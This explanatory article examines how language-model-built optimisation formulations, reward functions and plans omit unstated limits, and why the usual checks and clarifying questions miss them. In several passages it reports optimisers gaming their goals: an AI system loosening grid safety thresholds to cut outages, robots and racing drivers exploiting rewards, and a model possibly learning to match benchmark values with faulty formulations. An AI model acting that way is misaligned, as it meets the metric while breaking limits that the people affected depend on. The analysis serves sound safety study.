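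Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that for very capable systems in complex environments, writing a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. One of their examples is an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Someone who noticed this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Dantzig's run of vinegar, bouillon, bran and molasses is a small example of this problem.

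The paper's main result assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so finding that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes but still assumes that the groups are independent of each other. This assumption is far too pessimistic for a problem like the plant's, where one inequality rules out every illegal plan. It is more plausible for a system that can act in many unrelated ways, each with its own limits.

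Marklund and colleagues also show that a flawed objective can be useful if the system doesn't optimise too hard. Random behaviour is fairly safe in their model, and competence makes the system dangerous. At the plant, a random split has a 50% chance of being legal. But if somebody draws ten random splits and picks the cheapest, the result is legal only if all ten are. That happens about once in a thousand tries, so even an optimiser this weak would almost always break the permit.

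## Does the same failure appear in robot training, planning and automated design?

The same failure appears when something other than a mathematical solver optimises the goal, but few experiments have isolated it. In the clearest one, leaving the safety instruction out of the request made a four-legged robot run faster in simulation, but in the real world it fell on its face at the starting line. Other cases look similar but have different causes. The goal may have included the limit but given it too little weight, or a person rather than a model may have left it out.

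### Rewards as goals

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or a program by trial and error. The objective is a reward function that scores each step, and the optimiser is the training process, which adjusts the behaviour to maximise the total score. Such optimisers exploited badly written goals long before language models wrote any. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a six-legged robot from 2015 that flipped upside down to move quickly without its feet touching the ground.

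*Eureka* (2023) introduced a system in which a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. Each one is used to train its own robot. The user has to supply a separate fitness function, which scores the trained robots. The model then receives the best reward function and its results, and tries to improve it.

This loop can discard a limit even if the model writes it into a reward function. If the fitness function measures only speed, a reward function that penalises strain on the motors will probably train a slower robot, so it will lose to one without the penalty. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) warn in *DrEureka* that higher scores in simulation often come from over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally, which pushes the search towards reward functions without safety terms. The solver at the plant took the formulation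 as given, whereas the search in Eureka also selects the formulation and can favour one that leaves out a limit.

A reward is also a single number, so a limit usually has to enter it as a penalty. As the charge on solvent showed, a penalty that is too small may change nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative called a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the limit separate:

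```
maximise    expected total reward
subject to  expected total risk cost ≤ d
```

Eureka and the systems that followed it prompt the language model to write only a reward function, which leaves no place to state constraints separately.

### A robot with and without its safety instruction

DrEureka adapts Eureka for robots that have to work outside the simulator. Its main change to the reward step is a safety instruction in the prompt, and Ma and colleagues tested what happens without it. In the shorter prompt, they asked GPT-4 for a reward function that would make a Unitree Go1 robot run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. In the longer one, they added that the robot would run in the real world and should be steady, with its torso level at a height of about 0.34 metres and its legs moving smoothly within their joint limits.

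| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Left out | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

The two reward functions explain much of the difference. In simplified form, they are:

```
left out:   exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × jerkiness − 0.25 × rotation

included:   exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5 × tilt)
            × L × exp(−0.1 × jerkiness)
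```

Here *v* is the forward speed, *h* is the height of the torso, and jerkiness is the change from one action to the next. *L* is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4 supplied part of what the researchers wanted by adding the penalties for jerkiness and rotation to the first function without being asked. But that function has no term for posture, and the robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. Under the second function, a torso 0.2 metres too low would reduce the robot's reward by 63%. That function also multiplies its terms instead of adding them, so a robot that pushes a joint past its limit receives no reward for that step, however well it runs. This makes the penalty work almost like a constraint.

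The researchers left the limits out on purpose, and the model only partly made up for it. Because they kept the rest of the procedure the same, this is good evidence that the omission caused the fall. It is less clear which part of the omission was responsible, because the instruction combined a warning about the real world, which a model might have inferred, with figures such as 0.34 metres, which would have been harder to guess. The comparison also covers only one task and one model, which is now old, and seems to rest on a single final reward function for each prompt.

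The simulator also contributed to the failure. If it had modelled a dragging hip accurately, the gait would presumably have scored badly with either reward function. The plant's formulation had no such error, since its costs were right and it omitted only the permit.

### When the goal includes the limit

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward functions for a racing game. They asked for a driver that would win races while obeying the standard rules and showing good sportsmanship. In the main version of the system, a person commented on the best driver after each round. All 200 reward functions they analysed from this version had terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the track.

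The researchers counted a driver as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five drivers trained with expert-written rewards. With human comments, all ten runs produced a valid driver, but only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments. They saw some drivers gain an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

The problem may have been the weights, which set how much each term in the reward function counted. GPT-4o chose them, and the researchers took no special care over its choices. When they adjusted the weights of two weaker reward functions to match the best one, one driver improved, while the other finished in better positions but had more collisions. A small penalty for leaving the track can produce the same shortcut as no penalty, so a shortcut alone doesn't show that the model left out the rule.

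The 200 reward functions don't show what GPT-4o adds unprompted either, because the request mentioned the rules and the prompt defined when a car counts as out of bounds. A useful control would have been to ask only for a driver that wins races, but the study didn't include one.

Collision figures from simulated city driving need even more careful interpretation. *REvolve* (2024) uses human feedback to turn people's tacit ideas of good driving into reward code. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained new cars using two of these reward functions, in traffic with pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. The cars crashed in 77% and 93% of episodes, compared with 8% to 82% for four human-written rewards. The paper concludes that reward code from language models can't reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic.

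A car that drives further has more chances to crash. The human-written reward with the 8% crash rate produced a car that covered only 14 metres per episode. The car that crashed in 93% of episodes covered 1,284 metres and had 0.81 collisions per kilometre, the lowest rate in the comparison. The paper's proposed method had 1.61. Nobody checked which limits the model-written rewards lacked or what restoring them would have done, so these results are poor evidence of a missing limit.

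*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid puzzles and found mostly other kinds of mistakes. In one puzzle, the program has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the program learned to walk in circles and solved only about 5% of the puzzles. The other common mistake was misreading the simulator's interface, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

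Neither mistake is a missing limit. The user wanted the program to reach the goal, but the program was rewarded for walking. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that missing limits are the characteristic failure, because a puzzle about a key and a door has no budget or law to break. The researchers' automatic warning for such cases is triggered by a high reward and a low success rate. It would miss a robot that reaches its goal in an unacceptable way, because that robot's success rate is also high.

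### Plans that skip a precaution

A planner is an optimiser that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Many planners read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and language models can write these problems from a description. One file lists the possible actions, with the preconditions that must hold before each action and the effects it has. A second file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

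Preconditions do much of the work that constraints do in a mathematical program. Suppose that a maintenance robot at the plant has to open a solvent tank for inspection:

```
(:action drain
  :parameters (?t)
  :precondition (closed ?t)
  :effect (drained ?t))

(:action open-hatch
  :parameters (?t)
  :precondition (and (closed ?t) (drained ?t))
  :effect (and (open ?t) (not (closed ?t))))
```

The tank starts closed and full, and the goal is an open tank. The shortest plan is to drain the tank and then open the hatch. If the model leaves `(drained ?t)` out of the preconditions for opening the hatch, the shortest plan is to open it at once, with the solvent still inside. This plan is formally valid because every precondition holds when its action begins and the goal is true at the end. Deleting a precondition never invalidates a plan that worked before, so the shortest plan can only stay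 the same length or get shorter. We can tell without an experiment that the omission causes the dangerous plan here, but the example doesn't show how often models make this omission.

The published examples are mostly structural. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examines errors that OpenAI's o3-mini made when writing PDDL for simulated household tasks. In one, the model omitted the condition that the robot must be holding an object before putting it down. *Text2World* (2025) gives the example of unlocking a door without holding the key, and *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) describes a model that omitted the requirement that a person lie only on things suitable for lying on.

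Most plans of this kind fail in the real world or in a good simulator. A robot can't put down something it isn't holding, for example, so the error shows up and somebody can correct the file. But opening a full tank is physically possible, and a simulator that doesn't model fumes would report a success. A test run is therefore much better at exposing missing structural conditions than missing safety conditions. It can miss structural errors too. *Iterative Formalization* notes that they remain in the files of successful trials whenever the plan doesn't expose them.

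No published study appears to measure how often models leave safety conditions out of PDDL. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports missing predicates, wrong effects and swapped parameters in samples of 20 problems for which the planner found no plan or an incorrect one. A plan that reached its goal in an unacceptable way could count as correct and so be left out of these samples. Asking another model to look for missing conditions may not help much. In a preliminary test for *Text2World*, a model judging whether PDDL files contained semantic errors, including missing preconditions, was right only 55% of the time.

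### Adding the objective that was missing

Scientists who search for new molecules or materials by computer need a scoring function, because there are far too many candidates to test in a laboratory. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that revises the scoring function as it goes. An optimiser searches for the best candidates under the current objectives. One language-model agent then analyses the results and identifies their flaws, another proposes new objectives, and a third turns these into code. Scientists can comment along the way or let the system run on its own.

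The researchers compared SAGA with searches that kept the starting objectives throughout:

| Task | Starting objectives | Result without new objectives | Examples of what SAGA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | High potency, low toxicity, new structures | High predicted potency, but molecules poorly suited to being drugs | Metabolic stability, a drug-likeness filter |
| Magnets | Strong magnetisation, low supply risk | Unstable materials that lose their magnetism at too low a temperature | Thermodynamic stability, further magnetic properties |
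| Chemical separation | Product purity | Near-perfect purity, but needlessly complex equipment | Capital cost, process complexity |

The researchers gave SAGA its starting objectives, so people left the limits out in all three cases. The results don't measure how often language models omit limits, but they are better evidence of what an optimiser does with an incomplete goal. For antibiotics and magnets, the comparison used SAGA's own optimiser with the original objectives, so the search method was the same. SAGA's antibiotic objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, a separate program for generating molecules, which suggests that the objectives themselves helped and not just the extra rounds of search. But SAGA changes several objectives and their weights over a run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

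Of the three tasks, chemical separation is the most like a problem with a missing budget. Du and colleagues explain that a system rewarded only for purity may install equipment that has no effect on the separation, because the extra equipment doesn't change its reward. This resembles the tie at the plant when both lines cost the same.

For magnets, SAGA also turned some objectives into thresholds, which are close to constraints. These thresholds, such as a maximum supply-risk score, were meant to stop the search from improving one property at the expense of everything else.

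Including a limit doesn't guarantee that the final design meets it, because the score is only a prediction. The researchers made 28 of SAGA's antibiotic candidates and tested them on *E. coli*. Four blocked more than 80% of the bacteria's growth when combined with a compound that makes the cells easier to penetrate. Only one of those four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose, although low toxicity had been an objective from the start.

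SAGA's agents found the missing objectives because the bad candidates had flaws that anyone who knows the field would recognise. In the antibiotic run, they found that the top-scoring molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, a well-known problem in medicinal chemistry. A plan to make all 1,000 units on line A has no such visible flaw, so an agent would need information about the solvent to find anything wrong with the plan.

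## Why do the usual checks miss an absent constraint?

Developers usually check a formulation against its own code, a reference answer or the user's description. A limit that the user never mentioned is likely to be missing from all three, so a formulation can pass every check and still allow an illegal plan. A person who looks at the plan is more likely to notice the breach, but only if the plan shows signs of it.

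### What the solver reports

When a solver reports that a plan for a linear program is optimal, it can support this with a proof. For the plant's order of 1,000 units, the proof takes one line, with or without the permit:

```
without   4a + 7b = 4(a + b) + 3b            ≥ 4 × 1,000              = 4,000
with      4a + 7b = 8(a + b) − 2(2a + 0.5b)  ≥ 8 × 1,000 − 2 × 1,250  = 5,500
```

The first line holds because line B can't make fewer than zero units, and the second because emissions can't exceed 1,250 kg. Both proofs are correct. The first proof shows that no plan in the shorter formulation costs less than $4,000, which is true whether or not the plan is legal.

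Error messages help only when something fails. Zhou and colleagues call an error syntactic if the code crashes or the solver finds the problem infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies every constraint. They had a language model write code for the IndustryOR problems and gave it three rounds of self-reflection, in which it reviewed its earlier attempt and tried again. This fixed 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. The benchmark has 42 problems, so both percentages are based on small numbers of errors. Still, a gap is expected, because code with a semantic error runs normally and gives the model no error message to work from. Across seven benchmarks, self-reflection raised GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy on three, lowered it on three and made no difference on one.

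A missing constraint can't make a feasible problem infeasible, because removing a constraint can only add plans to the feasible region. But it can hide a warning that the user needs. If the plant received an order for 2,600 units, no legal plan would exist, since even line B alone would emit 1,300 kg. The solver would report this if the formulation included the permit, but without it the solver would return a plan that costs $10,400 and emits 5,200 kg.

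A report that the problem is unbounded is a more useful alarm, because it usually means that a limit is missing. Suppose the owner sells every unit for $10 and asks for the most profitable plan, with no fixed order:

```
maximise    6a + 3b              daily profit in dollars
subject to  a, b ≥ 0
```

The solver reports that profit is unbounded, so somebody has to work out what limits production. They will probably think of demand first. Once they add that the plant can sell at most 1,000 units a day, the solver no longer reports an error. It returns a plan to make all 1,000 on line A, which emits 2,000 kg, as before.

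In many problems, one constraint can hide the absence of another. Li and colleagues give the example of a company that ships goods to customers from warehouses with limited capacity. If the formulation omits the capacities but requires every customer to receive exactly what they ordered, total shipments are still finite. The solver reports an ordinary optimum, in which the cheapest warehouse may ship far more than it can hold.

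### Matching a reference answer

Researchers usually test a system by running its code and comparing the objective value with a reference answer. New problems have no reference answer, so this check is mainly useful for benchmarks and training. But benchmark scores influence which systems people trust, and a check that passes faulty formulations makes those systems look more reliable than they are.

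Value matching is weak because different formulations can have the same best value. If a constraint doesn't bind on the test data, leaving it out doesn't change the answer, as with the permit when the plant makes 600 units. Li and colleagues found that 580 of the outputs that matched the reference value, or 12%, were faulty. The share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM.

Value matching can also change which model looks best. SIRL, a model specialised in optimisation, matched the reference value more often than any of the other twelve models (90.3%), but it ranked seventh by share of outputs with no errors (71.9%). Its training included rewards based on what a solver returned, which may have taught it to reach the right value with formulations that experts reject, though the study didn't test that explanation.

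In *ORGEval*, Wang and colleagues give an example where the value carries almost no information. A planner wants to know whether some set of facilities can serve every customer within a budget *B*. Any such set will do, so the objective is a constant:

```
minimise    0
subject to  c[1]x[1] + ... + c[n]x[n] ≤ B        budget
            a[i,1]x[1] + ... + a[i,n]x[n] ≥ 1    for every customer i
            x[j] is 0 or 1
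```

Here *x*[*j*] is 1 if facility *j* opens, and *c*[*j*] is its cost. Suppose a language model writes 0.5 instead of 1 in the rule about customers. If *a*[*i*,*j*] is the share of customer *i*'s demand that facility *j* can meet, the solver may leave customers with half of what they need, yet the value is still 0. The example requires facilities that can meet part of a customer's demand, because the two rules are equivalent if every *a*[*i*,*j*] is 0 or 1. A formulation with no budget would pass the same test, and the solver could open every facility.

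Zhou and colleagues found a less extreme case in the output of their own system. The problem fixed total investment at 200,000 yuan, but the system wrote this as a maximum. The best plan spent the full amount anyway, so both formulations gave the same optimal value. If every investment lost money, for example, they would give different answers.

Other evidence favours value matching. Zhou and colleagues took 100 linear programs with reference formulations and automatically compared each system's formulation with the reference. Where this comparison disagreed with the result of value matching, a person examined both formulations. Value matching put the accuracy of their system at 49% and that of SIRL at 38%, while the human-verified figures were 47% and 36%. About one match in twenty was false, compared with one in five for SIRL in the OptArgus study.

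The choice of problems probably explains much of this difference. Variables in a linear program can be fractions, so a model can't wrongly leave out a whole-number requirement, a mistake that often doesn't change the value. Judging by the scores, the 100 problems were also harder, and a faulty formulation of a complicated problem may be less likely to reach the right value by luck.

Value matching is also better at catching harmful omissions than harmless ones. If leaving out a constraint lets the solver find a plan with a better score, the value changes. For an order of 1,000 units, the shorter formulation gives $4,000, which doesn't match the correct answer of $5,500. But somebody has to know the correct answer, and a reference based on the owner's request alone would also give $4,000.

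ORGEval compares the structure of formulations instead of matching values. It turns each formulation into a graph with one node for every variable and one for every constraint. An edge labelled with the coefficient joins a variable to each constraint it appears in. Two formulations are equivalent if renaming and reordering their parts turns one graph into the other. The algorithm tests this by repeatedly recolouring each node according to the colours of its neighbours, then comparing the final colours. Wang and colleagues prove that the test is correct for a certain class of graphs, and in their experiments the results stayed the same when they changed the numbers in the problems.

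This test would distinguish the plant's two formulations even for an order of 600 units, because one of them has an extra constraint. It still needs a reference formulation that includes the permit limit, because the graphs match if both formulations omit it.

### Translating the code back into words

*SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs no reference answer. A language model first lists the parameters, variables, constraints and objective in the description. Each constraint, and the objective, becomes an "anchor", a sentence such as "the two lines must make 1,000 units a day". The model writes code for each anchor. A second call to the model describes that code in words, and a third judges whether this description means the same as the anchor. If it doesn't, the system rewrites that code and repeats the check, for up to five rounds.

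This back-translation catches errors that produce no message, such as an upper limit coded as a lower one. With GPT-4o, the full system averaged 81.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks. The average fell to 72.6% without the correction loop, but only to 77.7% without the step that repairs code using the solver's error messages. The system beat the best competing method by 7.7 percentage points on average, and by 21.9 points on ComplexLP.

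These are gains in final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of faulty constraints the check detects or how often it rejects a correct one. They acknowledge that they haven't validated its individual verdicts against human judgement. The prompt that asks for a description of the code may also be flawed, because it includes the original anchor as a guide to sentence structure and length. The prompt forbids copying, but the model may still describe what the code was meant to do instead of what it does.

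Back-translation can find code that gets an anchor wrong but not an anchor that is missing, so the system checks only the constraints listed in the first step. In the paper's example of cutting wide rolls of material into narrower ones, the list has three constraints, although the description states only that the plan must meet the orders. The model added two structural constraints, that each cutting pattern must fit the width of the roll and that the number of rolls can't be negative. If the model had left out the width constraint, the later steps would have had no sentence to compare with the code.

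At the plant, the likely anchors are to minimise cost, make 1,000 units and keep both outputs non-negative. The shorter formulation expresses all of these correctly, so the loop would end without finding any errors.

### Specialist auditors

Li and colleagues' system, OptArgus, audits a finished formulation together with the description and the code. One language-model agent reads all three and selects which of four specialists to call. The specialists look for errors in the objective, variables, constraints and code. Later steps remove duplicate and weakly supported findings, and the system can report that it found no errors.

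The researchers compared it with a single auditor that had the same information and the same list of error types but did everything in one call:

| Test | Single auditor | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 484 correct solutions | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Top finding in the right category, 1,266 planted errors | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Top finding of exactly the right type, same errors | 33.9% | 40.3% |
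| F1 for any error, 6,292 real outputs | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| F1 for constraint errors, same outputs | 0.504 | 0.579 |

The biggest improvement is in false alarms. People will soon ignore an auditor that flags half of all correct solutions. Even the lower rate could be a nuisance with a good model. Kimi-K2.5 made errors in about 15% of its outputs, so if OptArgus flagged 14.7% of the correct ones, a user who checked 100 outputs would get 12 or 13 false alarms and at most 15 true ones.

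OptArgus's F1 score for constraint errors is only 0.579. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so either OptArgus missed at least 42% of the outputs with constraint errors, or at least 42% of its constraint alarms were false, or both. Li and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, and they recommend using the system as an aid, not as a certificate of correctness.

The small model that scores code in SemOPT can also be used to audit programs. Zhou and colleagues tested how often it scores a correct program higher than a faulty one. It did so in 74% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark, compared with 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 50% for random guessing.

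They also tested whether the score responds to the description. A problem about food required whole-number quantities, and code with that requirement scored 0.72. When the researchers changed the description to allow fractions and left the code alone, the score fell to 0.41. A check of faithfulness to the description should behave this way, but it also means that a formulation can score well by agreeing with a description that leaves out the permit.

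### Two plants with the same request

Better reading by the auditor can't solve this problem. Suppose the owners of two plants send the same request, for 1,000 units a day from lines that cost $4 and $7 a unit. One plant has the solvent permit. The other already captures all its solvent, so it can use line A without limit. The description, formulation and code are the same in both cases, so a check that uses only these can't distinguish the plants. Passing the shorter formulation would be wrong for the first plant, and rejecting it would be wrong for the second.

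An auditor with knowledge of factories could still point out that a permit might apply. The error types in OptArgus even include missing rules that people in a field take for granted, but its prompts discourage this kind of suggestion. The coordinating agent is told "Do not invent missing business rules". The constraint specialist must compare the rules in the text with the constraints in the formulation, and its prompt says it should usually report nothing if its reasoning is that a rule "may imply" something.

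Those instructions are reasonable for an auditor that would otherwise raise too many false alarms. But the false-alarm test counts every finding on a reference solution as a mistake, and the reference solutions contain only what reviewers could trace to the text. An auditor that raised a sensible concern about a permit would therefore score worse than one that did not. The 14.7% measures how often OptArgus objects to a faithful formulation, not how well it detects what the description left out.

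### What a reviewer would notice in the plan

A reviewer who knows the plant has information that these automatic checks lack. Gurobi's *Testing*, another part of its modelling guide, recommends starting with the solution, because people new to optimisation may struggle to review a formulation or its code. It suggests asking whether the objective value is plausible, plotting the result, and checking that the solution satisfies the constraints. It also suggests trying specific plans in the model, such as one with every variable at zero and one known to work.

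Several of these checks would pass the illegal plan. Code that tests feasibility would confirm that the plant makes 1,000 units and that neither output is negative. The plan with every variable at zero would correctly fail because it makes nothing. The plant's usual split of 400 and 600 units would be feasible, at the expected cost of $5,800.

Testing a plan known to work can reveal a constraint that is too strict but not a missing one, because removing a constraint never rules out a legal plan. To find a missing constraint, the reviewer would need to try a plan known to be unacceptable and see whether the formulation rejects it. But anyone who can name such a plan for this plant probably already has the permit in mind.

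Checking the objective value is more promising. The proposed plan costs $4,000, 31% less than the plant spends now, and a reviewer might wonder why nobody had found such a large saving before. But a lower cost doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because optimisation is meant to find savings and the best legal plan also costs less than the usual one. A plot would also help by showing line B idle. Trying plans at the extremes, which Gurobi also recommends, would lead a reviewer to ask directly whether the plant could run line A alone.

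A breach is easiest to notice when it affects something the plan lists. Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes were on the menu, so anybody could see the number was absurd. The plant's solution lists units and dollars, but not the 2,000 kg of solvent, because the formulation has no term for it. An environmental officer might work out the amount from the output of line A, but a production planner who checks only the listed numbers would find nothing strange.

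Experience with the system can make the breach even harder to notice. Running line A alone is legal for small orders, so after months of them the planner is used to seeing line B idle, and the first plan that breaks the permit looks normal.

A reviewer can also ask which constraints stopped the solver from finding a cheaper plan. A solver can list these binding constraints, and at the plant they would be the size of the order and the rule that line B can't make fewer than zero units. The formulation therefore contains no reason to use line B. Someone who knows that the plant has always used both lines could then ask why, and the answer might be the permit.

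## How much can be recovered by asking the user?

Asking the plant's owner one question, whether an emissions permit limits the use of line A, would reveal the missing constraint and perhaps the figures too. In tests with simulated users, models that could first ask questions recovered all the important hidden facts in about half of their attempts, and a more systematic method raised this to two-thirds. These results are more informative about gaps in a problem's structure than about permits, because a model has to consider that a permit might exist before it can ask about one.

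### Questions before the formulation

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, built a benchmark called OR-Clarify to measure how well models find out what a request leaves out. They split complete optimisation problems into single facts and randomly hid roughly half of the facts that met their criteria. This produced 100 incomplete requests with 178 hidden facts in total. A hidden fact might be whether a courier has to return to the starting point at the end of a route.

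The model receives the incomplete request and can question the user, played by another language model, for up to 20 turns. The simulated user is given the hidden facts but answers only the question asked. Once the model says it is ready to write the formulation, a separate judge checks which hidden facts its questions identified.

Ge and colleagues class a fact as core if leaving it out could change the problem or make the formulation materially wrong. A run succeeds only if the model recovers every core fact in the case. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with free-form and multiple-choice questions. Success rates ranged from 43% to 58%, and Opus 4.8 did best in both formats. The models asked only two to four questions per run on average.

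The judge also counted silent assumptions, such as when a model stated without checking that every route ends at the depot. It did not count cases where the model asked about the route or listed it as unresolved. The models made between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions per run. An average case hides 1.78 facts, so the models silently filled in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of what was missing.

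The plant's missing permit might not count as a silent assumption by this standard. A language model that overlooks emissions writes a formulation in which they are unlimited, without ever stating that they are.

OR-Clarify probably contains few limits like the permit. Ge and colleagues always left the numbers in the request and hid a fact only if the visible information didn't already imply it. For instance, they never hid a cap on production hours if the request included the figure of 15,000 available hours, so they would presumably have left a $300 budget or a 1,250 kg permit visible too. The hidden facts they describe are choices about how a problem works, such as whether unmet demand can wait until a later period.

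### A running list of gaps

Ge and colleagues also designed a questioning method, InterOPT, in which the model keeps a list of what it still needs to know. Each turn has four steps:

1. The model reads the request, the conversation so far and its current list. It looks for gaps in six areas: objectives, the scope of the decision, operational constraints, time boundaries, relationships between parts of the problem, and whether each rule is strict or flexible. It can add up to three gaps, and has to cite evidence for each from the request or the conversation.
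2. It decides whether to ask another question or stop.
3. If it decides to ask, it drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap on the list. A selector picks one, giving priority to gaps that could change the objective or the constraints.
4. The model marks that gap as asked, receives the user's answer and starts again.

A gap marked "asked" may still be unresolved, because the user may have given a vague answer. The list doesn't control when the model stops, so the model can stop while gaps are still open or continue when none are left.

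At the plant, a model using this method might list three gaps: whether either line has a maximum output, whether the plant must make exactly 1,000 units or at least 1,000, and whether it can store units overnight. The owner could answer all three truthfully without mentioning solvent. The request contains no direct evidence of a permit for the model to cite, although the owner might mention the permit if asked why the plant uses the more expensive line at all.

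For comparison, Ge and colleagues adapted the interview from ORPilot (Xie, 2026), a system that turns a conversation into a finished plan. ORPilot's interviewer asks at most one question per turn until the objective, decisions, constraints and data requirements are clear, then summarises the problem and invites corrections. All the results below come from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Question format | Method | Runs that recovered every core fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
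|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | No special method | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Free-form | ORPilot's interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Free-form | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Multiple choice | No special method | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT got its best result with multiple choice, recovering 617 hidden facts over 500 runs, compared with 461 without it. But it also asked nearly eight more questions per run, or about 25 for each extra fact. A company planning a warehouse might accept that many questions, but someone planning a children's party probably wouldn't.

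Most of the benefit in the multiple-choice format came from keeping the list. Success fell by 11.1 percentage points when Ge and colleagues removed the search for gaps, and by 6.0 points when they removed the step that drafts and compares questions.

With free-form questions, ORPilot's simpler interview did better than InterOPT by 4.5 points, although that difference is uncertain with only 94 cases. InterOPT's main problem in this format was stopping too early, which it did in 40.6% of runs. A second model that reviewed each decision to stop didn't help much. Used without InterOPT, it raised success from 47.2% to 49.4% with free-form questions and from 50.6% to 51.7% with multiple choice.

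Multiple-choice questions have another weakness when the missing limit is unusual, because the model may not include the right answer among the options. Ge and colleagues therefore added a fourth option that let the user type a correction. The plant's owner would need it if the other three options were all about machine capacity. In the version without InterOPT, the simulated user needed it for 132 of 1,129 answers. When Ge and colleagues removed the option and made the user pick the closest answer, success fell to 44.7%.

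### What an interview covers

Xie's paper includes the full transcript of an ORPilot interview about a supply chain. ORPilot asks nine questions before its first summary, covering the goal, the decisions, the number of time periods, the capacity of the production sites, limits on storage and transport, limits on particular routes, any other requirements, the types of location and the number of products. None of them mentions a budget, a law or a safety margin.

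The user would have had only two openings to mention a permit. One is the question about other requirements, but its examples are meeting customer demand and minimum production levels, which could steer the user towards similar requirements. The other comes after the summary, when the interviewer asks whether there is "anything I may have missed". In the transcript, the user responds to this second question with corrections, explaining that several costs and capacities don't change over time and that all the sites start with no stock.

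OR-Clarify can't show how useful such open invitations are, because its judge gives no credit for a vague catch-all question and its simulated user never volunteers a fact in reply. A real owner might well mention the permit in reply to one. But the business students missed many of their own objectives even with a week to think, so an invitation to add anything else may not bring much to mind, whereas a question that names permits gives the owner something to recognise.

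A constraint recovered in the interview can also be lost later. After the interview, ORPilot gives the user instructions on which data files to prepare. For the supply chain, a missing row in the production-capacity file means unlimited capacity, according to these instructions, and the code ORPilot wrote adds a capacity constraint only where it finds a figure. If someone left out one site's row for March, the solver could schedule any amount of production there that month. The user has to notice this convention among the specifications for 12 files.

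If the solver still found an optimum, no later step would catch the mistake. ORPilot revises its code when the solver returns an error or finds the problem infeasible or unbounded. Xie notes that most of ORPilot's failures on academic benchmarks were wrong answers that triggered no revision. In preliminary experiments, adding a language model to check the solution caused more problems than it solved, because the checker could reject correct answers.

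### Numbers that the model guessed

Sadeghi and colleagues focused on missing numbers, which are easier to find because the guessed values appear in the code. Their system, SAILOR, first has a language model write a complete program, guessing any value it needs. SAILOR then checks whether each number in the program appears in the user's description. Any number that doesn't is a guess, so SAILOR can ask the user about it.

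If the plant's owner left out the cost of line B and the model guessed $6, SAILOR would find 4 and 1,000 in the request but not 6, so it could ask the owner for the actual cost.

SAILOR also tries to ask the most useful questions first. It starts with a wide range for each guess, from a hundredth of the value to a hundred times the value, then changes the guess and solves the problem again to see what happens. An importance score between 0 and 1 combines four measures: how far the best objective value moves over the range, how quickly it changes near the guess, the shadow prices of related constraints, and how many of those constraints bind. The score for a question is roughly:

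```
expected drop in uncertainty × (0.5 + 0.5 × importance)
```

After each answer, SAILOR replaces the guess in the code, solves the problem again and recalculates the scores.

Sadeghi and colleagues tested SAILOR on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, in which they had replaced important numbers with phrases such as "a certain rate". The table shows the share of problems where the final objective value matched the reference answer, and the share that matched when SAILOR kept its initial guesses.

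| Benchmark | Initial guesses | After questions | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

Asking the user helps when a number is missing, but it can't fix a formulation with the wrong structure. On ComplexLP, the match rate was only 46.0% even with complete descriptions. When Sadeghi and colleagues switched the code-writing model to the weaker GPT-4o mini, the match rate on IndustryOR fell from 64.3% to 9.5%.

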